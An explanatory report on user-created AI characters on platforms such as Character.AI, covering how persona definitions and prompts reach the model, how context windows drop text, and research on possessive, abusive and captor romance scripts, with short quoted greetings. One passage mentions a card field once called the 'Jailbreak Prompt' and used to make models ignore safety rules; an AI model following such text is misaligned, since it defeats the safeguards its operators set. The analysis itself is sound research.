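# User-created AI characters and abusive relationship scripts: how persona definitions work, what they produce and how platforms moderate them

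## What character platforms are and who uses them

A character platform is an online service on which users write AI characters and publish them for other users to chat with. A character's creator describes it in ordinary words, and a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) plays it. Character.AI, which the former Google engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded in 2021, is the best known. JanitorAI, SpicyChat and Chub AI work the same way. The characters include therapists, trip planners and public figures, and *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) also mentions novelty characters such as cheese. Many others are romantic partners, and creators write some of these as jealous, domineering or violent towards the person chatting with them.

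### From the search box to the first reply

A user who wants a romance with some menace might search for "mafia husband" and get a page of listings, each with a picture, a name, a one-line tagline and the creator's username. *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) names "Cold Mafia Husband" among Character.AI's popular characters and describes forced-marriage plots as common there. On most platforms, users opening an account choose which gender of character they want to see and whether to hide characters meant for adult content, according to *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, a study of sixteen such services by Wei, Zhang and Tyson.

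She picks a character and its profile opens. The profile has a short description and a count of the messages other users have exchanged with the character, which indicates its popularity. On Character.AI, it also has a few machine-written conversation starters. Most platforms do not show her the longer instructions that some creators write.

When she opens the chat, she finds a greeting that the creator wrote in advance. In an invented example of a common type, it is two in the morning, she has been married for three months to a man she did not choose, and he is standing in the kitchen doorway asking why her phone was off. The greeting gives her a husband, a past and something to explain before she has typed anything. Once she answers, the model writes his part. Its replies tend to mix speech with gestures and facial expressions, which CNN (2025) identified as one of the differences between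 Character.AI and ChatGPT.

To produce those replies, a language model computes how likely each word or word-fragment in its vocabulary is to come next in the text so far. The software picks one of the likelier pieces, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The probabilities come from training on an enormous amount of human writing. Many platforms then train the model further to stay in character better.

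On a character platform, the model generates each reply from a prompt containing the persona definition (everything the creator wrote to specify the character), the conversation so far and the user's latest message. Lee and Joseph (2025), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, describe the greeting, the character's opening message, as the initial seed for both the language model and the user. It shows the user what kind of scene they are in and gives the model lines to continue. A greeting from a suspicious husband makes further suspicion more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because the user's own messages also become part of the prompt and can change the scene.

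The model doesn't store the chat between replies, so the software resends the text each time. The context window is the limit on how much of that text the model can process. When a chat outgrows the window, some of it must be left out, usually the oldest messages. This matters because users can save a chat and resume it weeks later. Most of the platforms that Wei and colleagues studied offer fairly large windows, and many sell larger ones by subscription.

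In role-play on these platforms, the user and the model each write a part in a shared fiction, including narrated actions. The user's part is easy to forget when discussion focuses on chatbots. Blake and colleagues note that the 14-year-old boy at the centre of a 2024 lawsuit against Character.AI talked to a *Game of Thrones* character and also spoke as a character of his own.

### Companion apps and general assistants

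Journalists and researchers often call all of these products "AI companions", but they differ in who creates the character and who talks to it. A companion app such as Replika gives each user a private partner, which the user customises and nobody else meets. Wei and colleagues left Replika out of their sample for that reason. A general assistant such as ChatGPT has no fictional identity by default and mostly does tasks, though a user can ask it to play a part. A character platform has a public catalogue, and in most chats the user is talking to a character that someone else wrote.

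When a companion app produces something cruel, the company may be to blame, and perhaps the user who steered it there. On a character platform, the character's creator may also be responsible, because they may have written the cruelty into its description. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus among users about whether platforms, creators or users are responsible for unwanted replies. The researchers also doubt that "companionship" describes what most people do on Character.AI. In the character descriptions and Reddit posts they studied, people mainly wanted intimate role-play and stories. Companionship and role-play can overlap, since someone can return to one Character.AI character every night for a year and treat it as a Replika user treats a Replika.

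### What came before the models

People wrote scenes together long before character platforms existed. Kieserman and colleagues trace the practice to text role-play and fan fiction on LiveJournal, Reddit, Discord and dedicated role-playing sites, where people improvised scenes with each other or wrote new stories about characters from books and films. Many characters on Character.AI still come from fandoms. In a collection of 2.1 million English-language greetings from the platform, Lee and Joseph tied roughly one character in four to a specific fandom, using a method chosen to undercount rather than overcount. They regard the result as a new form of fan fiction, in which one user sets the terms of a story and another writes it out with a model.

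The main change from forum roleplay is that a model now writes the part another person used to write. That person could get bored, dislike where a scene was heading, step out of character to ask whether to go on, or log off. A model will do some of these things if its training or the platform's filters make it, but it has no stake of its own in the scene. The character's creator, who wrote the opening, is also absent when somebody else plays it.

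Labels are also less useful on character platforms. Archive of Our Own, the large fan-fiction site, relies on very specific tags that tell readers what a story contains, and this works because the story already exists when someone tags it. The creator of a character can tag only the premise, because a user and a model write the rest of the story later.

Role-play with a model also has advantages over role-play with a person. A user can stop a scene at any moment without letting anyone down, and no one else has to read material they would rather avoid. Lee and Joseph cite research on fan writers who take drafts to an AI because they feel self-conscious about showing them to peers. The same shyness may well lead people to role-play with a model, particularly when they would hesitate to propose the theme to a human partner.

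### How many users, and how young

Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users in October 2024, according to a New York Times figure cited by Lee and Joseph. The company still gave a figure of 20 million in August 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI CEO Envisions Future With 'AI Friends'*. Kieserman and colleagues put the number of characters at 18 million. Across the 5.76 million characters they collected between April and August 2025, the median character had exchanged 733 messages with all its users combined. Among the 1,468 most popular, the median was about 28.8 million. The number of characters with a trait is therefore a poor guide to how many people encounter that trait in a chat, and the two can differ by orders of magnitude.

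For the rivals, the available numbers are website visits. Wei and colleagues, whose paper appeared in February 2026, took monthly figures from toolify.ai, an index of AI services:

| Platform | Monthly visits |
|---|---|
| Character.AI | over 100 million |
| JanitorAI | 102.8 million |
| SpicyChat | 34.4 million |
| PolyBuzz | 19.1 million |
| LoveScape | 17.2 million |
| CrushOn.AI | 16.2 million |
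| Chub AI | 10.6 million |

Jones reports in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* that Similarweb, a different counter, put Character.AI at about 184 million visits a month in late 2025, plus millions of app sessions. One devoted user may make dozens of visits a month, so JanitorAI's 102.8 million visits don't show that it is larger than Character.AI, which has 20 million users. The table does show that the audience extends well beyond one company.

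Character.AI's users were young, though estimates of their ages vary. The company said that more than half belonged to Generation Z or Generation Alpha, a range that then included people in their late twenties. Lee and Joseph cite Similarweb's estimate that more than half were 24 or younger. Blake and colleagues analysed 4,172 users of the platform's official Discord server and found that half were between 13 and 17, 61.9% were female or non-binary, and 59% made their own characters. These were the most engaged users, the kind who join a server to request features, so their ages can't be generalised to all users.

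*Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025), a Pew survey published in December 2025, found that 64% of US teenagers used chatbots. According to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*, 9% reported using Character.AI, compared with 59% for ChatGPT. The United States has a little over 20 million people aged 13 to 17, so 9% is nearly two million. A year later, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reported a similar figure: the company held more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

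That makes minors a tenth of US accounts, but their share of the people chatting was probably higher before the company restricted teenagers. Old accounts accumulate whether or not anyone uses them, and CNN noted that the platform still did not verify users' birth dates in July 2025. People who did chat spent an average of 80 minutes a day on it, according to the chief executive's figure in The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*.

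Character.AI closed open-ended chat to under-18s on 25 November 2025, according to *Character.AI*, a guide from eSafety, Australia's online-safety regulator. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. On 2 December it announced a buyer, which plans to keep the platform running if the court approves (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026).

### Scripts, coercive control and harm

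A creator can define a character by traits alone, such as being cold, rich, sarcastic or fond of dogs. The kitchen greeting also establishes how two people relate to each other, since he questions her and she accounts for herself. A pattern of this kind is a relational script. The term "script" comes from Roger Schank and Robert Abelson, who used it in the 1970s for the stock sequence of events that people expect in a familiar setting, such as a restaurant. A relational script is the sequence that both parties expect in a particular kind of relationship, such as between captor and captive or between a jealous partner and the one who placates him.

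Some of these scripts follow the pattern that specialists in domestic abuse call coercive control. The sociologist Evan Stark, whose 2007 book *Coercive Control* did most to establish the term, argued that much domestic abuse is at its core a sustained campaign to take away a partner's freedom, which counting separate assaults misses. English law made controlling or coercive behaviour an offence in section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015. Government guidance describes controlling behaviour as acts that make a person subordinate or dependent by isolating them from support, exploiting their resources and regulating their everyday life, and coercive behaviour as assaults, threats, humiliation and intimidation used to harm, punish or frighten.

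The offence requires that one person behave this way towards another repeatedly or continuously, that the two be personally connected, and that the behaviour have a serious effect on the victim, such as making her fear violence on at least two occasions. A chatbot is not a person in law and the wife in the kitchen is fictional, so a role-play can reproduce the whole pattern of coercive control, including monitoring, isolation and threats, without anyone having suffered it.

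It helps to distinguish a text that describes abuse from a chat that enacts it and from harm to a human being, because evidence about one is routinely offered as evidence about another. Kieserman and colleagues note that the descriptions they analysed show how creators want a character to behave but can't show how it does behave. A model may play a brutal husband more mildly than he was written, or a filter may block him.

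The content of a chat is also an unreliable sign of harm. Blake and colleagues suspect that some research on harmful chats has mistaken teenagers trolling a bot for teenagers in distress, and they note that Anthropic's automated classifiers often marked *Dungeons & Dragons* games as harmful content. Wei and colleagues, who set out to measure unsafe replies, still acknowledge that a world of only inoffensive characters "would lack depth".

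Any harm may also start from a text that does not look abusive. The character in the 2024 lawsuit was modelled on Daenerys Targaryen, a fantasy queen, and a search for possessive husbands would not have found her. Yet the boy's mother alleges that his relationship with chatbots on the platform led to his death by suicide. These scenes are also written in the second person, which weakens the protection that fiction gives. When the husband tells "you" to stop seeing your friends, he is addressing the wife in the story, but the order could also apply to the reader's own friends.

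## How a persona definition is written and reaches the model

On Character.AI, a creator writes a character by filling in a web form with five text boxes, of which only the name and greeting are compulsory. Kieserman and colleagues recorded the boxes and their limits in 2025. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) reports that the company kept all its services open when it filed for bankruptcy. The table gives the character limit for each box and shows how a creator might fill the boxes for Rob, an invented and mildly jealous boyfriend.

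| Box | Limit | What the creator writes for Rob |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 20 | Rob |
| Tagline | 50 | Your boyfriend. Hates it when you're out late. |
| Description | 500 | I'm a joiner, I support a terrible football team and I'd do anything for my girlfriend. I just like to know where she is. |
| Greeting | 4,096 | Rob is on the sofa with the television off when you get in. "You said ten. Who drove you home?" |
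| Definition field | 32,000 | Rob and {{user}} have lived together for a year. Rob is jealous of {{user}}'s friend Sam. When {{user}} has been out, he asks who was there. He never shouts. If {{user}} gets upset he says sorry, and later he brings Sam up again. |

The name field's twenty characters leave room for more than a name. "Cold Mafia Husband" takes eighteen and includes a temperament, a line of work and a marriage. The tagline mainly helps users find characters, but Rob's also states the user's relationship to him. The description mostly adds personality. The form asks how the character would describe themselves, which invites a first-person answer, and in Rob's answer his wish to know where the user is sounds like devotion.

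The greeting sets the scene and shows how the character talks. In Character.AI's somewhat menacing sample greeting, a neighbour named Rob knocks to say that his power is out, and he won't leave. His short questions set a style that the model is likely to continue. Since July 2025, creators have been able to add several greetings. They can also tick a box that makes the model write a new variation for each chat.

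The definition field is for specific instructions on how the character behaves and answers, and it suits rules of the form "when she does this, he does that". Rob's definition sets out a cycle in which he questions her, apologises if she is upset and returns to the subject later. The greeting contains only the questioning, so a model working from the greeting alone might have Rob say good night and never mention the evening again.

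The other settings cover a picture, a voice, up to five tags and who can open the character. New characters are public by default, but a creator can make one private or unlisted. An unlisted character doesn't appear in search results, but anyone with the link can chat with it. Character.AI designed the form for one character, but Kieserman and colleagues found many creators using it to define a whole family or classroom of characters.

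### Which boxes creators fill in

Most creators leave the longer fields empty. In Lee and Joseph's sample, 33% of characters had a description and only 4% had a definition. Even the quick version of the form required a greeting, according to an earlier draft of their paper. So for most of these characters, any relational script had to be in the greeting, perhaps supplemented by the name and tagline.

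The 4% figure is probably too low, because creators can tick a box labelled "Keep Character Definition Private". Lee and Joseph's crawler, which ran from July 2024 to January 2025, took its data from the characters' pages, so it presumably recorded no definition when a page didn't display one. They don't mention this problem in their account of the data. Kieserman and colleagues list the privacy box but don't give its default setting, so the size of the undercount is unknown. Still, creators would have to be hiding more than nine in ten definitions for half of all characters to have one. The 33% figure for descriptions isn't affected, because descriptions appear on the public profile.

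A bug in the crawler may have lowered the figure a little more. It led the researchers to discard nearly all of 193,570 characters with very long greetings, whose creators may also be the most likely to write definitions. Even if all of those characters had definitions, the share would rise only to about a tenth.

Both percentages are also shares of characters rather than chats. Creators whose characters attract millions of messages may well write longer definitions. If so, a user who picks from the top of the listings would encounter a full definition much more often than one time in twenty-five.

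Hiding the definition also affects the person chatting. If Rob's creator ticks the privacy box, a user sees him waiting on the sofa but not the instruction to bring Sam up again after apologising. When he does it, she can't tell whether the creator wrote that behaviour or the model produced it without being told to.

### The test with 90 copies

Some of the text a creator enters may not reach the model. Storychat, a smaller platform, says in its user guide that a character's short and long bios are only for human readers and don't affect its replies. The replies depend on the description, which serves the same purpose as Character.AI's definition field, and on the first message.

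Kieserman and colleagues made 90 copies of one character on Character.AI. In 40 of them, they wrote "I'm 21 years old" in a single box, using the tagline, description, greeting and definition field for ten copies each. When asked how old they were, 39 of these 40 copies gave the right age and one refused to answer. The researchers concluded that the platform passes every box to the model. A tagline written to attract clicks is therefore also part of the character's instructions.

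In the other 50 copies, the boxes contradicted each other. For example, one gave the age as 21 and another as 61. The researchers first put conflicting ages in the greeting and one other box (the description, the definition field or the tagline), then in three boxes, and then in all four. The model seemed to follow a rough order of priority for some combinations, but it didn't consistently use the age from any one box. As the number of conflicting ages grew, the model became more likely to give an age that appeared in none of the boxes.

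A likely explanation is that the model has no rule for treating one field as authoritative. It computes its next words from all of the text together, and contradictory text leaves several answers plausible, including wrong ones. A creator who writes "he never shouts" in the definition field but has Rob shouting in the greeting can't be sure whether he will shout in the chat.

The test is limited as evidence about relational scripts. The researchers asked directly for a single fact, an age, whereas jealousy is a tendency that may or may not appear over many replies. Every conflicting combination included the greeting, so they never tested the description against the definition field alone. They also didn't test whether the model takes in all of a 32,000-character definition.

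### Character cards

Text written for Character.AI's form stays on Character.AI unless someone copies it out. Elsewhere, many creators use character cards, files that a user can download from one service and load into another. A card is often a picture of the character with the text stored inside the image file. Chub AI is a repository for these cards, according to *When Forum Etiquette Becomes Prompt Engineering*, an episode of the podcast My Weird Prompts.

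SillyTavern also uses cards. It is a free program that people run on their own computers and connect to a model of their choice. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of people in romantic relationships with AI, describes SillyTavern as part of a group of open-source tools that allow less restricted role-play. Users of these tools swap advice on romantic prompts in Discord servers, some of which have more than 50,000 members.

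A card divides the persona definition into more parts than Character.AI's form does. The table below mostly follows *Character Design*, SillyTavern's guide for creators.

| Part of the card | What it contains | When the model receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Facts about the character and their world, at any length | With every request |
| Personality | A summary in a few words | With every request |
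| Scenario | The circumstances of the conversation | With every request |
| First message | The greeting | At the start, then as part of the chat history |
| Example dialogue | Sample exchanges that show the character's voice | Until the chat needs the space |
| System prompt | General instructions, in place of the program's own | With every request, near the beginning |
| Post-history instructions | Further instructions | With every request, after the chat |

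The scenario lets a creator describe the relationship separately from the character's personality. Rob's creator could leave his personality as "loyal, funny, insecure" and write in the scenario that he has found a message from Sam on her phone. Another creator could keep the personality and replace the scenario with a camping trip. The example dialogue can also establish a relationship script, because it shows the model how a typical exchange goes. If the sample user always gives in to Rob's questions, the model has a pattern in which questioning works.

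Character.AI's form has no equivalent of the post-history instructions, which come after the user's latest message, at the end of the prompt. Creators value that position because the last lines tend to strongly affect what the model writes next. If Rob's card has "Rob does not let the subject of Sam drop" in this field, the software adds that sentence directly after the user's request each time she asks him to stop. SillyTavern's guide lists the field as the "Jailbreak Prompt", a name left over from its use in getting models to ignore their safety rules.

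Cards also use placeholders. The software replaces {{user}} with the name of the person chatting, so if she calls herself Jess, the model receives a sentence about Rob being jealous of Jess's friend Sam. Creators on Character.AI use the same placeholder. Kieserman and colleagues quote one text that describes a man as "fiercely protective and possessive of his girlfriend, his Angel, {{user}}". If Jess chats with him, the instructions name her as his girlfriend before she types anything.

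### How the software builds the prompt

Each time Jess sends a message, the software rebuilds the prompt. It commonly starts with the general instructions, followed by the permanent text about Rob, the example dialogue, the chat so far including her new message, and any post-history instructions.

Character.AI has released Prompt Poet, the tool it built for this job. In a post about the tool, the company's engineers describe a prompt as a function of a template, the current data and a token limit. (A token is a word or a piece of one, about four characters of English on average.) The template has gaps for items such as the character's and user's names, which the software fills in for each request. The post's sample template includes an instruction for the character to be helpful and never harmful to humans, but the sample is a demonstration and doesn't show what the live platform sends along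 with a character like Rob.

Each prompt is nearly identical to the previous one except for the newest message, so Character.AI stores most of the intermediate results to avoid paying to compute them again. According to a summary of a Character.AI engineer's talk in ZenML's *LLMOps database*, the system takes about 95% of the computation from this store and does only the remaining 5% afresh. Without the store, the engineer said, "we would be bankrupt like tomorrow". The store doesn't work as a memory, so the model still can't use a message that the software has left out of the prompt.

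### What drops out of a long chat

The context window, which limits how much text the model can process at once, has to hold both the persona definition and the chat. Suppose that the window is 8,000 tokens, that the permanent text about Rob has grown to 600 tokens, and that an exchange (one message from Jess and one reply) takes 300. Leaving aside the platform's own instructions, the number of exchanges that fit is

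(8,000 − 600) ÷ 300 ≈ 24.7

so the model can work with 24 complete exchanges, and the 200 tokens left over are enough for a short greeting.

In the third exchange, Jess writes that she doesn't like being questioned about Sam and wants Rob to stop. He apologises, and while her message remains in the prompt, it makes further questions less likely. At the 25th exchange, the software has to start removing the oldest text, beginning with the greeting and the first exchange, and by the 27th it has removed her objection. The prompt still contains the unchanged instruction that Rob brings Sam up again later, but no record that she asked him to stop.

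Rob won't necessarily start again at that point. If he has behaved well for twenty exchanges, the prompt contains twenty exchanges in which he doesn't ask about Sam, and a model tends to continue what it has been given. Jess may also have repeated herself, but she has to keep doing so to hold her position, while the creator wrote the instruction once and the software resends it at every turn.

The number of exchanges that fit depends on the size of the window and the length of the replies and the definition. With the same Rob and a window of 32,000 tokens, 104 exchanges fit, so the loss comes later but still happens. At 100 tokens an exchange, the 8,000-token window holds 74. A definition that filled Character.AI's 32,000-character field would come to roughly 8,000 tokens and leave no room for chat in the smaller window. SillyTavern's guide gives an example from the days of much smaller models,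 in which a 1,000-token definition in a 2,048-token window leaves space for about three exchanges. The program turns its token counter red when a definition takes up more than half the window.

A character with only a greeting, which seems to be the common kind on Character.AI, may lose its script in the same way. SillyTavern sends the first message once, after which it is the oldest part of the chat. If another platform treats it similarly, a greeting-only Rob will have no written reason to be jealous once the greeting drops out of the model's context. The model will have only his name, his tagline and the recent conversation. If he and Jess have been arguing about Sam, the argument can sustain itself, since each new accusation becomes material for the next. But after thirty exchanges about cooking dinner, there is little in the text to prompt the model to make Rob jealous again.

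### How memory features change this

Losing this material upsets users, and Pang and colleagues describe people grieving over memories lost after a model update. Platforms have responded with several ways to keep text in the prompt after the original messages are no longer included.

In 2025 Character.AI gave all users a box in each chat for up to 400 characters of fixed information, but did not guarantee that the AI character would recall it (Blockchain.News). A larger upgrade followed in April 2026, according to RoboRhythms' *Character AI Lorebook and PipSqueak 2 Update* (2026). The new tools include Story Memory, where users pin important messages, and Facts, which automatically collects details about the characters and their relationships and lets users edit them (Blockchain.News). Users can also write their own backstory and rules into Story Memory, according to the company's announcement,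 which traeai reposted. Paying users get more pins. A $4.99-a-month subscription launched in September 2026 adds extra pins and a bar that shows how full the memory is, according to *introducing PipSqueak 3, ShortSqueak, and (c.ai) lite* (2026).

With these tools, Jess could pin a note that Rob has agreed to stop asking about Sam, and it would remain after the 27th exchange. The note wouldn't delete the creator's instruction, so the model would receive two contradictory texts. The test with conflicting ages gives no reason to expect that the model would always follow Jess's note. That test didn't compare a pinned memory with a definition, so it's possible that Character.AI gives pins more weight.

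Automatic memory could work against her. It collects relationship details such as "Rob is jealous of Sam", and once saved, that detail would give Rob a lasting script even if his definition contained only a greeting. Her objection may not be saved, because it is a request and the feature is designed to record facts.

Summaries carry a similar risk because they have to be short. Storychat, which summarises chats as they go along, says a free user's summary can hold 1,000 characters and one on its most expensive plan 10,000. Jess's first 24 exchanges would run to nearly 29,000 characters. A 1,000-character summary of them might well mention that the couple had argued about Sam but leave out who had asked for what.

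A lorebook is a more selective kind of memory. It stores notes under keywords, and the software adds a note to the prompt only when its keyword appears in the chat. Character.AI's two newest models support lorebooks. If Rob's suspicions were stored under the name of Jess's friend Sam, they would stay out of the prompt while he and Jess talked about football and be added as soon as she mentioned Sam. A user could spend many pleasant evenings chatting with Rob without seeing that side of him.

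### What Character.AI has not published

Character.AI hasn't published enough detail to show how closely the worked example matches its platform. In its September 2026 announcement, the company promises that its new model, PipSqueak 3, keeps better track of a chat, but it doesn't give the size of the context window. It also hasn't published the exact instructions it adds to a creator's text or what happens to the greeting in a long chat. The best available clue is second-hand. According to *Character Training at Scale*, a set of third-party notes on the company's engineering, Character.AI's software gives character definitions priority over the conversation when a prompt grows too long. If that is right, the creator's words stay in the prompt longer than the user's, as they do in Jess's chat.

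The same notes describe another influence on a character, which isn't visible in its written definition. Users can rate each reply from one to four stars, and the ratings mainly affect the character that received them. The company says the ratings don't alter the underlying model. The notes suggest that they help select among possible replies, but this is a guess. If so, Rob might sulk more with later users because early users rated his sulking highly, even if his creator hadn't changed his definition.

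Users also choose which model generates Rob's replies. New chats now start on PipSqueak 3, while existing chats stay on the model the user picked. ShortSqueak writes brief replies in the style of text messages, and subscribers can use other models. The same persona definition can therefore produce somewhat different versions of Rob on the same day, even if users say the same things to him.

Other services disclose more. Chai, a rival app with about five million user-made characters, invites outside developers to submit models to play them, so it has to explain what the models will receive. Its developer guide, Chaiverse's *Prompt Guiding Explained*, lists a name, a persona and an example conversation. SillyTavern's code is open, and its users can inspect the assembled prompt before it goes to the model. On Character.AI, outsiders have to infer from characters' answers what the model received,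 as Kieserman and colleagues did when they asked 90 copies their age.

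## Which relationship scripts creators write

Two research teams have studied the text that creators write for Character.AI. Kieserman and colleagues labelled about 2,500 characters by hand, and Lee and Joseph mostly used software to sort 2.1 million greetings. Both found many romances in which the character has more power than the user. Neither team read any chats, so their figures describe only what creators wrote.

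### A close reading of 2,468 characters

Kieserman and colleagues started with Character.AI's site index, then collected the other characters published by the creators it listed. From the resulting 5.76 million, they took two sets. The popular set combines the 1,000 English-language characters with the most interactions and the 1,000 with the most upvotes, for a total of 1,468 after removing duplicates. The random set has 1,000 English-language characters, half of which had fewer than 800 interactions.

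Two of the researchers developed labels for the relationship between character and user. Agreement on the labels was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). Unhealthy attachment was easy to spot because creators tend to use words like "jealous" and "obsessive", but power imbalance was harder to agree on.

| Label | Popular set | Random set | What the label covers |
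|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate relationship | 63% | 51% | Physical or emotional intimacy that exists or that one side wants, from a marriage to a secret crush |
| Power imbalance | 26% | 16% | Unequal money, social status or physical power |
| Unhealthy attachment | 18% | 9% | Controlling or coercive behaviour, often in a romance |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% | Verbal abuse, physical aggression or a generally violent character |

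One character can have several labels. Rob, the invented boyfriend who keeps asking about Sam, would count as an intimate relationship and an unhealthy attachment, but probably not as violent, because he never shouts. The paper doesn't report how much the last three labels overlap, so the share of popular characters with at least one of them could be anywhere from 26%, if the labels overlap as much as possible, to 66%, if they don't overlap at all. For the random set, the range is 16% to 37%.

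Romance may be more common than the table suggests. The researchers put 32% of the popular set and 43% of the random set into a "general" category, which includes characters as different as therapists and a parasitic blob of slime. They suspect creators meant some of these for romance. Only 5% of popular characters had a clearly non-intimate relationship with the user. The counts for the other labels may also be too low, because the researchers presumably couldn't read hidden definitions.

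### What counts as violent

The violence label covers yelling, humiliation, slapping and shooting, whoever the target is, and includes characters who harm themselves. It also covers characters whom the creator only describes as ruthless or cruel, and those with a violent occupation, such as a "SerialKiller Husband". The examples in the coding rules include "Violent to everyone but you" and a character who is the victim of a father who used to scream abuse at him.

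The 22% is therefore not the share of popular characters who hurt the user. Kieserman and colleagues say that characters were violent towards users more often than the other way round, but they give no separate figure for characters who were violent towards users. The choice of rule could matter a lot, because members of the mafia and other crime groups make up 8% of the popular set. If all of them got the violence label for their occupation, they would account for more than a third of the 22%.

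Power imbalances vary just as much. In one popular character's greeting, a celebrity boss answers his assistant's complaint about her workload with "Good girls don't talk back, do they?" In another, the user is a tourist in Romania who has taken a liking to the prince. The two are also unequal, but the greeting contains nothing sinister.

### Why the popular characters look harsher

All four labels are more common in the popular set than in the random set. Intimate relationships are about a quarter more common, while violence is nearly twice as common and unhealthy attachment exactly twice as common. The popular set's greater share of romance can't explain all of the larger increases in violence and unhealthy attachment. Chance probably doesn't explain them either, since with 1,000 characters, sampling error would move the random set's 12% for violence by only about two points either way.

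The comparison doesn't establish that users prefer controlling and violent characters, though they may well do so. The creators of popular characters may write longer texts, in which a researcher would be more likely to find a jealous line. If search results favour characters that already have many chats, characters that succeed early will keep gaining chats whatever their scripts. The two sets also differ in other ways. Characters from existing fandoms make up 57% of the random set but only 39% of the popular one, and school settings are more common among popular characters (20% against 14%).

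Lee and Joseph found that 1.6% of the characters they collected accounted for more than 80% of all interactions, so the popular set is the better guide to what users encounter.

### Sorting 2.1 million greetings

Lee and Joseph started with the creators featured on Character.AI's homepage and moved from each creator to the people that creator followed. They took at most five characters per creator, chosen at random, so that a few prolific writers couldn't dominate the sample. They then kept only the English greetings of more than 50 letters.

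To find recurring plots, or tropes, the researchers first masked the names of people and works so that the software wouldn't just sort the greetings by fandom. One program converted each greeting into a list of numbers, with similar lists for greetings that had similar meanings. Another program looked for dense clusters of at least 250 greetings, which the researchers then read and named. They left out greetings of more than 500 letters, about 15% of the total, because these tended to distort the clusters. The results therefore provide little evidence about the most elaborate openings.

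Human annotators checked the software's labels by reading each greeting and choosing from four tropes, the one the software had assigned and three picked at random, or answering that none applied. They agreed with the software 69% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In most of the disagreements, which made up about a quarter of all greetings, the annotators saw none of the four tropes, including the one the software had assigned.

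The test was also fairly easy. The random alternative to a mafia romance might be a therapist or a human-cat hybrid in need of adoption, which few people would confuse with it. Success doesn't show that the method can tell a mafia romance from an arranged marriage to a mafia boss. The researchers advise using the figures to compare tropes with one another, not as absolute measures.

Mafia romance ranked third among the tropes by number of interactions, behind first encounters with strangers and high-school friendships and crushes. The top fifteen also included two arranged-marriage tropes, one of them set in royal courts, and one about fights with boyfriends. Each of these had roughly 4% of all interactions or less, so no single trope dominates the platform.

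High-school crushes, the most popular romance trope, are mostly innocent. Lee and Joseph describe both parties as shy, and the tension comes from their awkwardness. The boyfriends and husbands in the relationship-drama clusters range from supportive to abusive, so the size of those clusters doesn't measure how common abuse is.

### Who has more power

Lee and Joseph asked two graduate students to read 300 random greetings each and compare the user's power with that of the other people in the greeting, without telling them the purpose. The students judged the user less powerful in 42.8% of their responses and more powerful in 16.8%, and saw no clear difference in the remaining 40.4%.

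An automated comparison gave the same result. Software collected the words that greetings linked to "you" and to other characters with the verb "to be", then scored them on two scales, weak to strong and man to woman. On average, the words for users were weaker and more feminine than those for other characters. Greetings tended to describe the user as "alone" or "a new student" and the other characters as "rude" or "cold".

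Students described the user and character as unequal in power in about 60% of responses, whereas Kieserman and colleagues found a power imbalance in only 16% of random characters. The figures are compatible because the researchers asked different questions. A student could tick "less powerful" for a shy newcomer facing a confident classmate, but the power-imbalance label usually required something more definite, such as wealth, rank or physical force. A single percentage for characters that dominate the user is therefore ambiguous unless the measure is given with it.

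Gender follows a similar pattern. The students saw the user as more feminine than the other characters in 33.3% of responses and less feminine in 9.7%. Of the popular characters whose gender Kieserman and colleagues could identify, 87% included at least one man and 17% at least one woman; the figures overlap because some characters define several people. The typical harsh script thus has a man dominating a user whom the text treats as a woman, whatever the user's own gender. Rude, jealous girlfriends are also easy to find on Character.AI, but the most popular boyfriends attract far more chats.

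### Four recurring scripts

The researchers didn't sort their characters into the four scripts below, so there is no percentage for each. But the examples they quote repeatedly fit these scripts, which differ in where the character's power comes from, what the user has to do and what the user gets in return.

**The possessive partner** has power over the user because he treats her time, friends and movements as his business. One creator describes a man as "possessive, bordering on obsession", and another writes that the character "Never lets you leave the apartment." The user's role is to stay close, explain her absences and reassure him. In return, he treats her better than he treats other people. One creator, whose character has 38 million interactions, writes that he can be harsh "but is much nicer to you" and "Will kill for you."

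The reward in this script is hard to separate from the control, because his jealousy is the story's evidence that he loves her. A user who talks him out of it also removes much of what made her special. This script is the closest to coercive control as English law describes it, because he can isolate and monitor her throughout the relationship without hitting anyone.

**The abuser to be won over.** This man causes pain and withholds affection, and the user has to work out how to change him. A creator in the random set writes that the character is abusive and hates the user, then adds, "you suddenly found a way to make him fall in love with you". Kieserman and colleagues observe that violence in such stories is an obstacle the user must overcome to reach the relationship, and that it doesn't always deter her from pursuing it.

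A greeting with 23 million interactions also excuses the abuse. After describing how the character yells and slaps, the narrator says that "he's just like this because of his short temper" and asks, "You both love each other....right?" Because the greeting addresses the user as "you", it gives her excuses for him along with her role. She can reject them in her first message, but only by contradicting the opening.

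Lee and Joseph found a version without violence in a cluster about boyfriends who would rather play video games than pay attention to the user. Here too she has to earn affection from a man who isn't offering it, but the worst she faces is neglect.

**The captor or mafia husband.** He has power over the user from the start because she owes money, has been kidnapped or has entered an arranged marriage. One popular greeting puts her "in the clutches of the mafia" because of a debt, and another begins, "You had been captured by the task force". She can't simply leave him as she could a boyfriend, so she has to bargain, obey or find his softer side.

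She gains protection and rank. In one yakuza story, everyone in the underworld knows "never to mess with Bushida Ryu's spouse". In the same text, the danger he protects her from comes from his own work. A character named "Mafia Boss Fling" had nearly 134 million interactions, and organised crime appears in 8% of popular characters, compared with 3% of random ones.

Captivity itself may not have the same appeal. Kieserman and colleagues separately labeled high-stakes situations, in which the user or character is in danger or can't easily get away, and found them in 10% of each set. But the label is broad, and also covers drunkenness and plots in which two people have to share a hotel room with only one bed.

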